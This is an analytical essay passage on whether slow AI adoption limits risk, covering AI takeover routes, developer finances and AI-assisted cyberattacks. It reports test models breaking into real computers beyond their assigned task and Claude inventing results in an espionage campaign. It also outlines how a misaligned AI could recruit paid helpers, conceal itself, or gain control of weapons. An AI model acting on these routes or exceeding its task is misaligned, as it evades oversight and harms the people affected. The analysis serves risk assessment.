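The incidents are much weaker evidence that a model would try to take control of anything. Each involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no attempts to hide and no aims beyond the task. One model stopped when it realised that its target was real, although it usually continued when researchers replayed the situation. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but newer models still took harmful actions in about 30% of runs of one simulated version, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

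The recklessness weakens the dependence argument, whose premise is that an AI would think about its own survival. A system intent on finishing a task might damage something it relied on without considering the consequences.

Breaking into a computer also falls far short of giving an AI lasting power, since the owner can disconnect the computer once they notice. How far an AI can get this way depends on how well developers isolate their tests and how well everyone else secures their systems. A lower rate of AI adoption would have made no difference in the four incidents, but Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them all.

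### Persuading or paying people

An AI without a body could ask people to act for it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They may be right, but an AI with some money wouldn't need that skill. A courier or freelance engineer who accepts an ordinary job at the usual rate is acting in their own interest, and may never learn what the job is for.

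An AI that talks to enough people can also recruit helpers even if it is not very persuasive. If one person in a million (an invented rate) would agree to a harmful request, an AI that asked 500 million people would find 500 helpers. A company that monitored its model would probably notice long before the model had asked everyone. But the number of potential helpers depends on the number of conversations, which is already very large even though AI assists with only a small share of working hours.

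Finding a few hundred helpers is very different from commanding a workforce. Every extra helper might tell the police, which is why Vermeer lists concealment among the things an AI would need. Lee can imagine a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. He thinks this would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people, but hopes they wouldn't put up with it. An AI could probably get that kind of obedience only after employers or governments had given it authority over people, and slow adoption does hold that back.

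### Weapons and infrastructure

To control weapons or a power grid, an AI must be deeply integrated, but only into a few institutions. A model that recommends targets can mislead an officer, but the officer can still refuse to act. If an army lets a model fire its weapons directly, no officer can refuse. In another post, Cotra describes a later stage at which every country relies entirely on an automated military. Cotra thinks AI systems could then trivially take over if they wanted to.

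Slow adoption in the rest of the economy is weak evidence of how soon militaries will automate. The US military was already using Maven heavily while most US employees still didn't use AI every day. An army may also feel that it has to be at least as fast as its enemy, so a country could automate its air defences while its insurance companies were still experimenting with chatbots.

Human control of weapons is a strong barrier to a misaligned AI while it lasts, but a few governments can remove it. The same is true of human control of a power grid, which a single operator may be able to remove.

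### Gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Its starting point is that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful.

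Governments also rely on people. They need workers to tax, and they need soldiers and officials to carry out orders, which those people can refuse to do. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can often take less notice of them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that every government would be tempted to do the same if AI did most of the work, collected the taxes and policed the streets. People could still vote, but strikes and protests would have much less force.

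The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their money to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen even if each AI system did exactly what its user asked, so aligning individual systems would not be enough to stop it.

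Low adoption is a real barrier here, because this route requires AI to replace people across most of the economy and government. Workers keep their influence while employers need them. But the barrier can start to weaken before adoption rises. If students expect AI to do a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then have more reason to use AI. Competition also pushes companies to use AI, since a company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide.

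Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow them down. People respond to what they believe is happening, so they may organise, strike or vote against AI well before it has taken their jobs, as they have resisted other technologies. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society more than its arrival.

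Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but think pressure in one part of society would undermine it in others. Jedlička's objection seems strongest in the early stages. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so people have the most power to resist while adoption is low. If they wait until AI can replace them, they may lose that power around the time they realize why they should object.

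### How fast could robots replace people?

Reliance on human labour restrains a misaligned AI only until machines can do the physical work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how quickly an economy could grow once AI could do all human cognitive work and direct robots to do the rest. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, on Overcoming Bias, presents an older version of the idea, pointing out that factories can double physical capital within weeks or months, but the supply of workers grows far more slowly.

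Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables from 2017 that record what 402 industries buy from one another. He replaces the workers with robots and chips, which the economy can manufacture, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together while supplying one another. Physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, output would double every 20 months.

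The beginning would be slower because the world has few autonomous robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, total economic output takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four. Factories might hire more people at first. On these assumptions, a misaligned AI that could already do every desk job would still need many people for years.

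Lee's experience with robots suggests that it would take longer. Six years before the debate, he thought that delivery robots from the company Starship were about to appear everywhere. They worked well, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks that no good humanoid prototype exists, and that going from one to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Human hands are hard to match, and robots break down.

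Binder has a reasonable answer to doubts about robots' hands. People with simple hook prostheses can farm and weld, and industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for decades, but they lacked a mind to control them. Breakdowns are a bigger problem for his estimate. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it wore out after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000.

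Binder also considers the possibility that robots never learn some tasks. He argues that if people had to do one task in 20, production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good reply to doubts about rapid economic growth, but it supports the dependence argument, because an AI that needs people for one task in 20 still can't do without them, however large the economy becomes.

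Low adoption today would delay such a build-out less than one might expect. Suppose factories make 10,000 useful robots in the first year and double production every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years, which is at the low end of Cotra's guess for the number of people AI now needs. If they start with an eighth as many, it takes thirteen years. When production doubles every d years, starting with a fraction f of the robots costs this much time:

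delay = d × log₂(1/f)

Binder thinks slow diffusion and regulation would also only postpone the outcome, because some country would eventually allow the robots and become much richer. He may be too confident, since governments might cooperate to prevent it or decide that the military risk was too great. But if the economy is slow only because robots are expensive, it will speed up once they become cheap.

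### Barrier, delay or irrelevance

| What a misaligned AI might do | Adoption it would need | Effect of low AI use in the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Shape later models | Internal use by one developer | Irrelevant to the influence itself, but delays harm that needs wider use |
| Break into computers | None, if the target is online | Irrelevant |
| Find human helpers | Light use by many people, or some money | Little protection |
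| Command a large workforce | Authority over employers or governments | Barrier |
| Control weapons or a power grid | Deep use by a few institutions | Barrier only if those institutions are slow too |
| Benefit from people's gradual loss of influence | Deep use across society | Barrier while it lasts |
| Survive without people | Automated mines, factories and power stations | Delay, probably of years |

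A misaligned AI could combine these routes. It might influence its successor inside the laboratory, where low adoption in the economy would not prevent this, and then wait for companies and governments to give that successor authority and control over machines.

Low adoption does help against nearly all of these threats in one way, by making a model less disruptive to turn off. When export controls made Fable 5 unavailable, its customers had barely begun to use it and could go back to other models. If hospitals, payment systems and armies had depended on it, officials who suspected a serious fault would have had to weigh the danger of leaving it on against the harm of switching it off. This advantage disappears if copies of the model are already running on computers that its developer doesn't control.

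## What happens when developers' revenue lags behind their investment?

AI developers order computing power years before they know how many customers will pay to use it, because data centres take a long time to build and the companies that build them want a promise of payment first. Developers get much smaller promises from their own customers, so if customers adopt AI more slowly than expected, developers must find the money for that computing power elsewhere.

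In October 2026, Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering showed how large this mismatch can be. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had committed to pay cloud providers at least $475 billion and would owe much of it no matter how little customers used Claude. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its customers could cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had signed contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future services.

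Suppose a developer has revenue of $40 billion and has agreed to pay $100 billion for computing power in two years' time. If revenue doubles every year, it will reach $160 billion, enough to pay the bill and have $60 billion left for everything else. If it grows by 30% a year, it will reach only about $68 billion. In general, revenue R covers a bill C after t years only if it grows each year by at least:

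(C / R)^(1/t) − 1

In this example, that is about 58% a year. Growth of 30% would be strong for most companies, but it would leave this one $32 billion short.

The developer could survive the shortfall. If revenue kept growing by 30% a year and the bill stayed at $100 billion a year, revenue would overtake the bill in the fourth year. The developer would have to raise about $45 billion to cover the second and third years, and investors might provide it if they expected the growth to continue. The pressure on a developer therefore depends on investors' confidence as well as its sales. Investors can lose confidence within weeks, when the developer may still have years left on its contracts for computing power.

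### Does the lag still exist?

OpenAI's revenue lags behind its investment, but Anthropic's has nearly caught up with its current costs. Anthropic's figures below come from its filing, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), except for the proceeds of its flotation. Those come from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures come mostly from leaks to journalists.

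| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss in that quarter | $0.6 billion | About $13.5 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | About 50% |
| Computing power | $895 billion committed | $856 billion planned |
| Money available | $147 billion in September, plus $81 billion from the flotation | Reportedly $130 billion |

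Anthropic's small loss looks more like the result of too little computing power than too few customers. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed the loss mainly on $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations and $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice. Such power costs significantly more than power ordered years ahead, so a company with too much capacity would have had little reason to rent it.

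Anthropic's larger risk is in later years. It has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments by the end of September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would come to about $68 billion, almost enough for the first payments. After that, the payments average about $116 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise by about 70% to cover them, before staff and other expenses. Two more quarters of growth at the latest rate of 47% would be more than enough, but quarterly growth had already slowed to that rate from 144%.

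Anthropic told investors in a filing that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Companies list nearly every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic expects trouble. The payment dates are much better evidence of its exposure because the company has signed the contracts.

OpenAI's position is worse. The company expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in this year, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion next year, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below plan.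 In October the company had reportedly expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

Annualised revenue scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so for a growing company it can be well above what the company earned over the past year. OpenAI put its annualised revenue for 2025 at more than $20 billion, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* uses leaked accounts to put OpenAI's revenue for that year at $13.07 billion. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. If its annualised revenue is $50 billion in January 2027 and grows at a constant percentage rate, it will have to reach about $190 billion by December to meet that forecast.

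OpenAI could survive missing that target. If the $130 billion is all cash, it would cover nearly three years of losses at this year's rate. But the company is already having difficulty raising more. According to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), it cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion. Meanwhile, its projected computing bill rose by more than 40% between February and July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

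A developer can run short of money even while the adoption gap is shrinking. Slow adoption explains little of OpenAI's recent trouble. GPT-6.2, the model it released in November, disappointed customers, who could buy from Anthropic or Google instead. Businesses and consumers were spending more on AI shortly before OpenAI's growth stopped. In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI together had about $27 billion in revenue, roughly 50% more than in the second. Customers' use grew faster than their spending, because price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between those quarters.

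Google depends much less on AI sales than OpenAI does because it can also pay for computing power with its advertising profits. It still plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). A few years of disappointing AI revenue would be expensive for Google but would threaten OpenAI's survival.

### What might a developer do for money?

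A developer whose revenue lags behind its investment might release models sooner. A new model earns nothing from customers while its developer is still testing it. If the model would bring in an extra $20 billion a year, four more weeks of tests would delay about $1.5 billion of sales. That delay would matter more to a developer with a large bill due, which might drop the slowest tests first, such as those that let an agent work for days. Those may also be the tests most likely to show how the agent behaves when nobody is watching closely.

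OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but any link to financial pressure is only inferred. The same is true of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released while trying to raise money. Early testers complained that GPT-6.2 was hard to work with, which might suggest that OpenAI rushed it but is not a safety failure. The model's poor reception gives developers a commercial reason to be careful, because its weakness seems to have deprived OpenAI of some of the growth it needed.

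Developers whose revenue lags can sell advertising. OpenAI has been explicit about the financial motive. Its spokesman answered questions about flat revenue by saying that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly", Landymore reports. Annualised advertising revenue has risen from $2 billion to $3 billion, according to 虎嗅网, but is still only about 6% of total revenue.

Advertising can make it profitable to keep people talking to a chatbot for longer than is good for them, which gives a company less reason to fix a model that people enjoy too much. ChatGPT had no advertisements at the time of the GPT-4o update, so advertising can't have caused that model's flattery. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's behaviour to sell advertising.

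Charging by use creates a similar incentive, since Anthropic earns more when an agent takes more steps to reach an answer. But a business that sees the bill is more likely to object to the extra steps than a lonely person is to object to a conversation they enjoy.

**Developers may accept riskier customers.** OpenAI also expects new income from cybersecurity. Selling these tools to defenders could make everyone safer, but limiting access to trusted users works only if the developer turns away some people who are willing to pay, which is harder when it needs the money. OpenAI recently reversed a decision to stop supplying its models to Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. Cursor isn't a particularly dangerous customer, but judging by its timing, the reversal may be a sign that OpenAI has become less willing to turn down business.

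Military contracts are a less convincing example, because the US Defense Department's 2025 agreements were with Google, which had plenty of other income, as well as with developers that relied on investors. Companies also have other reasons to work with governments, including influence and a belief that the work is right.

Leicht's argument about computing power implies that a developer can give its own researchers any capacity it can't sell, which could widen the gap between the AI it has internally and the AI available to the public.

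The immediate effect on research might be small. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, compared with $2.4 billion on serving customers. Even if every customer had left, the freed capacity would have given researchers only about a quarter more computing power. Data centres still under construction could have a much larger effect. If Anthropic ordered one mainly for customers who never came, it would owe most of the money anyway, so using it for research would cost little extra.

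Disappointing sales could also make a company more eager to automate its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believes this would be reluctant to give competitors its spare computing capacity. Some AI companies that ordered too much capacity, however, are trying to rent out the excess, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Weak demand could plausibly lead a company to shift from sales to research, but no clear case of this has become public.

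Developers may cut spending. Work on preventing rare disasters is an easy target because it brings in no immediate sales and people may not notice its absence for years. Work that makes models more reliable or harder to hack is easier to defend because customers pay for those qualities.

Anthropic's legal structure offers some protection. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust can elect a majority of the board, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to close a safety team. But Anthropic has to pay its suppliers whoever controls the board, and if it can't, it has to cut spending somewhere.

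Having money makes it easier for a developer to be cautious. On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's flotation, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A company waiting for its next model to rescue its finances would have found a delay much harder, though the announcement doesn't prove that the money from the flotation made the difference.

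If a developer failed, its creditors would want the best price for its remaining assets, including its model weights and records of customers' conversations. A new owner could drop most of the developer's safety commitments because they would only be company policies, and staff who understood the models' faults might leave before the sale.

If a leading developer collapsed, the most likely buyers would include the large cloud companies, which have the computers to run its models and are sometimes already owed money by the developer. Nearly half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A sale to a cloud company might be safer than an auction to the highest bidder, but it would concentrate power further. No leading developer has collapsed, so these consequences remain hypothetical.

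### Could slow adoption starve the frontier?

Lower revenue could also make the transition safer by slowing the development of stronger models. If customers buy less AI, investors may provide less money, so developers could afford fewer chips and researchers, and models would improve more slowly. On this view, the extra time would partly make up for the lost safety work.

The argument fails if investors keep paying despite weak sales, or if research continues at the same pace with less money. For many years both seemed likely. Demand for video games and general progress in manufacturing helped make chips cheaper, whether or not anyone used the most powerful AI models. Google funded its AI laboratory DeepMind partly as a long-term bet, and meanwhile got useful products from it, such as speech synthesis. These examples are less relevant now that frontier developers are committing hundreds of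 billions of dollars, more than a research grant or a successful speech tool could pay for.

Epoch AI argued, using figures from 2025, that investors' caution would soon slow the growth of computing power. Investors could in theory pay for a thousand times more computing power at once, but being wrong would be ruinous. They are more likely to pay for perhaps ten times more, wait to see how much revenue the new models bring in once they reach customers, and then decide whether to invest more.

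Each round of investment also takes longer than the last. A developer can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year. A new data centre usually takes one to two years, and a new factory for advanced chips four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a developer's computing power adds about a year to the wait. At the 2025 rate of growth, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power around 2030, but these delays would push that back to about 2035.

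Investors have not waited this long to put in more money. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed almost $900 billion, most of it for computing power it had not yet used. OpenAI expanded its plans while making heavy losses. Epoch AI did allow that investors might learn to judge models before customers had used them, and that developers might build faster. It also expected that developers could keep increasing the computing power used for training for another year or two by diverting it from other work. So even if investment slows now, the effect on models might not be visible for some time.

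OpenAI's trouble raising money is an early sign that investors respond to sales. The response could be strong if computing capacity and revenue depend on each other. *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (Estrada, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed close to $10 billion for each gigawatt of computing capacity between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI may have been able to sell only as much as its computers could serve, or its sales may have determined how many computers it could afford. If both are true, a cut in investment would reduce later sales, which would reduce investment again.

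Even so, a shortage of money is an unreliable way to slow AI development. It affects future orders but does little about data centres that developers have already paid for. If automated AI research becomes powerful within two years, most of the delay would come too late. A shortage would also hurt companies unequally, and Google might gain ground while its rivals ran out of money. Alignment researchers need money and computing power too, so slower progress at the frontier helps them less if they lose their own budgets at the same time.

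### What would a bust leave behind?

A bust could eventually make computing power cheaper, because data centres would outlast the companies that ordered them. Suppose an advanced chip costs $4 an hour to provide, of which $3 repays the cost of the chip and the building and $1 covers electricity and upkeep. The original owner has to charge more than $4 to make a profit. If the owner goes bankrupt and somebody buys the data centre for a tenth of what it cost, the new owner can profit at any price above $1.30.

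Unlike slow adoption alone, a bust would therefore bring back something like the old hardware overhang. If researchers then discovered a much better training method, they could immediately try it on a scale they couldn't have afforded before. Criminals could run many copies of an open-weight model, and so could hospitals that had put off using AI because of the price. University researchers could afford safety experiments that only large companies can run today. The effect would fade as demand recovered or the chips aged, especially if nobody was ordering replacements.

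A few signs of such a surplus have appeared in late 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%* (2026) reports that rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30% to 40% within weeks. But part of the cause was a new US export rule that temporarily left more chips on the American market. Developers also faced higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres to house new chips, and none of these factors means that customers had lost interest in AI.

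Other prices went up. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that by late November the rent for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, had risen by nearly 60% in a year, even as Nvidia's shares fell by almost half from their October peak. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of newer chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, but Elon Musk said that clusters large enough to train major models were still getting more expensive, according to 财联社. If that continues, cheaper chips will first benefit people who run existing models, while training a new frontier model will not get cheaper.

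## Do attackers adopt AI faster than defenders?

A criminal can download a new open-weight model and use it the same day. A hospital that wants to use the same model for defence has to find the money, check that it keeps patient records private, test it alongside old medical equipment and train busy staff. Attackers skip nearly all of this, so slow adoption gives little protection against them.

Attackers can also put up with more failures. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempted break-ins, each attempt costs $50 and a success is worth $10,000. A hundred attempts cost $5,000 and bring in $20,000 on average. A hospital would throw out a defensive tool that was wrong 98% of the time. If p is an attack's chance of success, V its value to the attacker and c its cost, a criminal who doesn't expect to be caught profits whenever:

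p × V > c

As AI gets cheaper, c falls, and organisations that were once too small to be worth attacking become targets. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's expects this to happen to small and mid-sized companies.

That is why Kapoor and Narayanan don't rely on slow diffusion to prevent misuse. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they focus instead on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders. They think society can shift that balance by getting better at withstanding attacks and recovering from them. They doubt that restricting models would work for long, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. If restrictions work for only a few months, they want governments to use that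 time to strengthen defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism comes partly from earlier tools. Fuzzers, which search for flaws by automatically feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs, have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. They became mainly defensive tools, partly because defenders could run them with deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim such transitions are painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

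The comparison with fuzzers is only partly reassuring. A fuzzer can show that a program crashes, but turning the crash into an attack used to take rare expertise. Anthropic found that frontier models have largely removed the need for that expertise when a flaw already has a published fix.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, thinks a permanent ban on spreading dangerous capabilities would be invasive and ineffective. A government can track the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres. But any fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, gets cheaper to reproduce, so the government would have to watch a growing number of people who need less and less equipment. Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer to build defences.

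In her account, the buffer begins once people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts therefore lengthen the buffer, as do delays in releasing open models. Many of the defences she suggests don't need AI, such as teaching the companies that run critical infrastructure what attacks to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack.

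The open-weight lag gives a rough idea of the buffer's length. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January 2026. On 3 December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

The lag is somewhat longer for cyber capability, at six to seven months in Barry's October estimate. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag varied by test in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only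 matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI ran fewer of the longer tests and gives them less weight. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2 was similar in cyber capability to a closed model four months older.

Half a year is a large difference at the current pace of progress. Lyptus Research estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. A model six and a half months behind the frontier would therefore handle tasks a little less than half as long. But the frontier model of half a year ago may already be good enough for most attackers.

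Defenders may also have less time than the lag suggests, because attackers may get more out of models that are already available. Toner worries that someone will find a technique that suddenly makes widely available models much better at hacking. Mozilla's experience as a defender makes this plausible. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes Mozilla's rapid progress both to better models and to better techniques for directing them and filtering their output. Attackers could learn similar techniques without waiting for a new model.

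### What defenders can do in six months

Whether six months is long enough depends on how fast people install repairs. Suppose a patch exists on the first day, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every h months. After t months, the share still exposed is:

2^(−t/h)

| Months since the patch came out | Half install it every 3 months | Half install it every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
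| 2 | 63% | 89% |
| 4 | 40% | 79% |
| 6 | 25% | 71% |

The faster group has patched most of its systems by the time attackers get an equally capable open model, while the slower group has barely started. But someone must first find the flaw and write the patch. If that takes four of the six months, both groups have only two left to install it, and even the faster group would still have 63% of its systems unpatched.

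Real organisations seem closer to the faster group, at least for the flaws that matter most. According to Poireault, the Moody's report gives a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting, and 107 days for others. The data are from February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so patching times may have changed. The formula may also be too optimistic about later months, because the systems that stay unpatched longest are often the hardest to patch, such as a hospital scanner that only its manufacturer may update.

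Z.ai (Zhipu AI) created a small buffer of its own in August, when it withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If half of the systems still vulnerable install a patch every three months, about a tenth would install it in two weeks.

### Who moves first after a flaw becomes public?

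Attackers usually move much faster than the typical owner of a vulnerable system. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers took an average of three days to begin exploiting high-severity flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to the security company Rapid7. The title of Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, gives the same company's wider figure. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) finds that, of 332 flaws exploited between late 2024 and mid-2026, 36% were first attacked within a day of publication.

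A longer record seems to contradict this. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) examined 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The median time from publication to confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and 47% of the flaws took more than a year. Part of the difference is probably that officials may confirm exploitation long after it begins, while CrowdSec's software detects attacks as they happen. A sample of recent flaws also can't include those that attackers will first use three years from now.

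Both patterns can be true, which is hard on a hospital with a small IT department because it has to install some patches within days and also clear years of old ones. But attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws, so a hospital that picks the right patches can do much less work. Heaton's 1,656 are fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 248,000 public records they were compared with.

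AI makes it harder to choose which patches to install because it increases their number. Poireault notes that Microsoft broke its record for security updates in three consecutive monthly releases this year. Each patch protects only the customers who install it, and it reveals a flaw that attackers can look for in everyone else's copy.

Some defenders have become much faster. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months. That is roughly 14 times its earlier monthly rate. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla says that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maintainers have a fix.

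Unlike most defenders, Mozilla can read and change the code it defends and send fixes straight to users. A hospital mostly runs other companies' software, so it has to wait for those companies to release a fix and then check that the fix doesn't break anything else.

Even Mozilla is vulnerable between publishing a fix and shipping it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. It produced working attacks on all six Firefox releases tested, for about $1,000 of computing each. GLM-5.3 needed less than two days, which is shorter than the week between updates to Firefox and Chrome. The whole effort cost over $100,000, including building a realistic test environment, and a similar effort against Chrome failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox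 versions also relied on an unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about the overall balance between offence and defence, but they recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship.

### AI in real attacks

In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic said the attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Claude sometimes overstated or invented its results. A business might have stopped using it because of such errors, but the attackers could ignore the failures and keep what they had stolen. They also used a closed model with safeguards, so not every attacker has to wait for open weights.

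More cases followed in 2026. In August, suspected Chinese state attackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country, according to Booz Allen. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes an October attack in which AI helped a suspected China-linked group take control of 25 servers. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports signs that AI agents were used in a breach at a European government body.

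Such cases are still a minority of known attacks. Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter, Townsend reports. The true share could be much higher, because a fraudulent email that a model wrote may look like any other. Moody's noted that no publicly documented campaign by real attackers had matched the scale of the break-ins that AI models carried out during OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests. It attributed this to the cost of computing and restricted access to the best models, and expected neither to last.

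Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests another reason. Criminals already use AI to improve deceptive emails and copy websites, but Sanabria had seen no increase in their use of zero-days. His best guess is that they don't need new flaws while years-old ones still make money. If he is right, attackers also have an adoption gap, because they, like other users, take up AI quickly where it saves work and ignore the rest. In that case, defenders who fix old flaws could push attackers into using AI capabilities they have so far ignored.

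Microsoft is more pessimistic. The company warned in October that attackers had gained the advantage by using AI to work faster and on a larger scale, according to *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026). Microsoft sees a great many attacks, though it also sells protection against them.

GLM-5.3 offered a partial test of these fears. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued this autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of new harm. A wave of critical flaws, nicknamed "Black October", then came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) still largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it". He now expects an expensive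 period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

Lambert is right that the most alarming predictions haven't come true so far. But events after August can't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had several extra months to find and fix flaws. As with GPT-2, the precaution may have worked, or the danger may have been exaggerated.

### When both sides have better tools

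When attackers and defenders both invest more, the side that benefits can change. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) models this for ground invasions and attacks on software, and finds that growth in investment favours attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

A simplified version for software shows why. Suppose a program has n serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have an independent chance p of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, and the chance of having at least one usable flaw is:

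1 − [1 − p(1 − p)]^n

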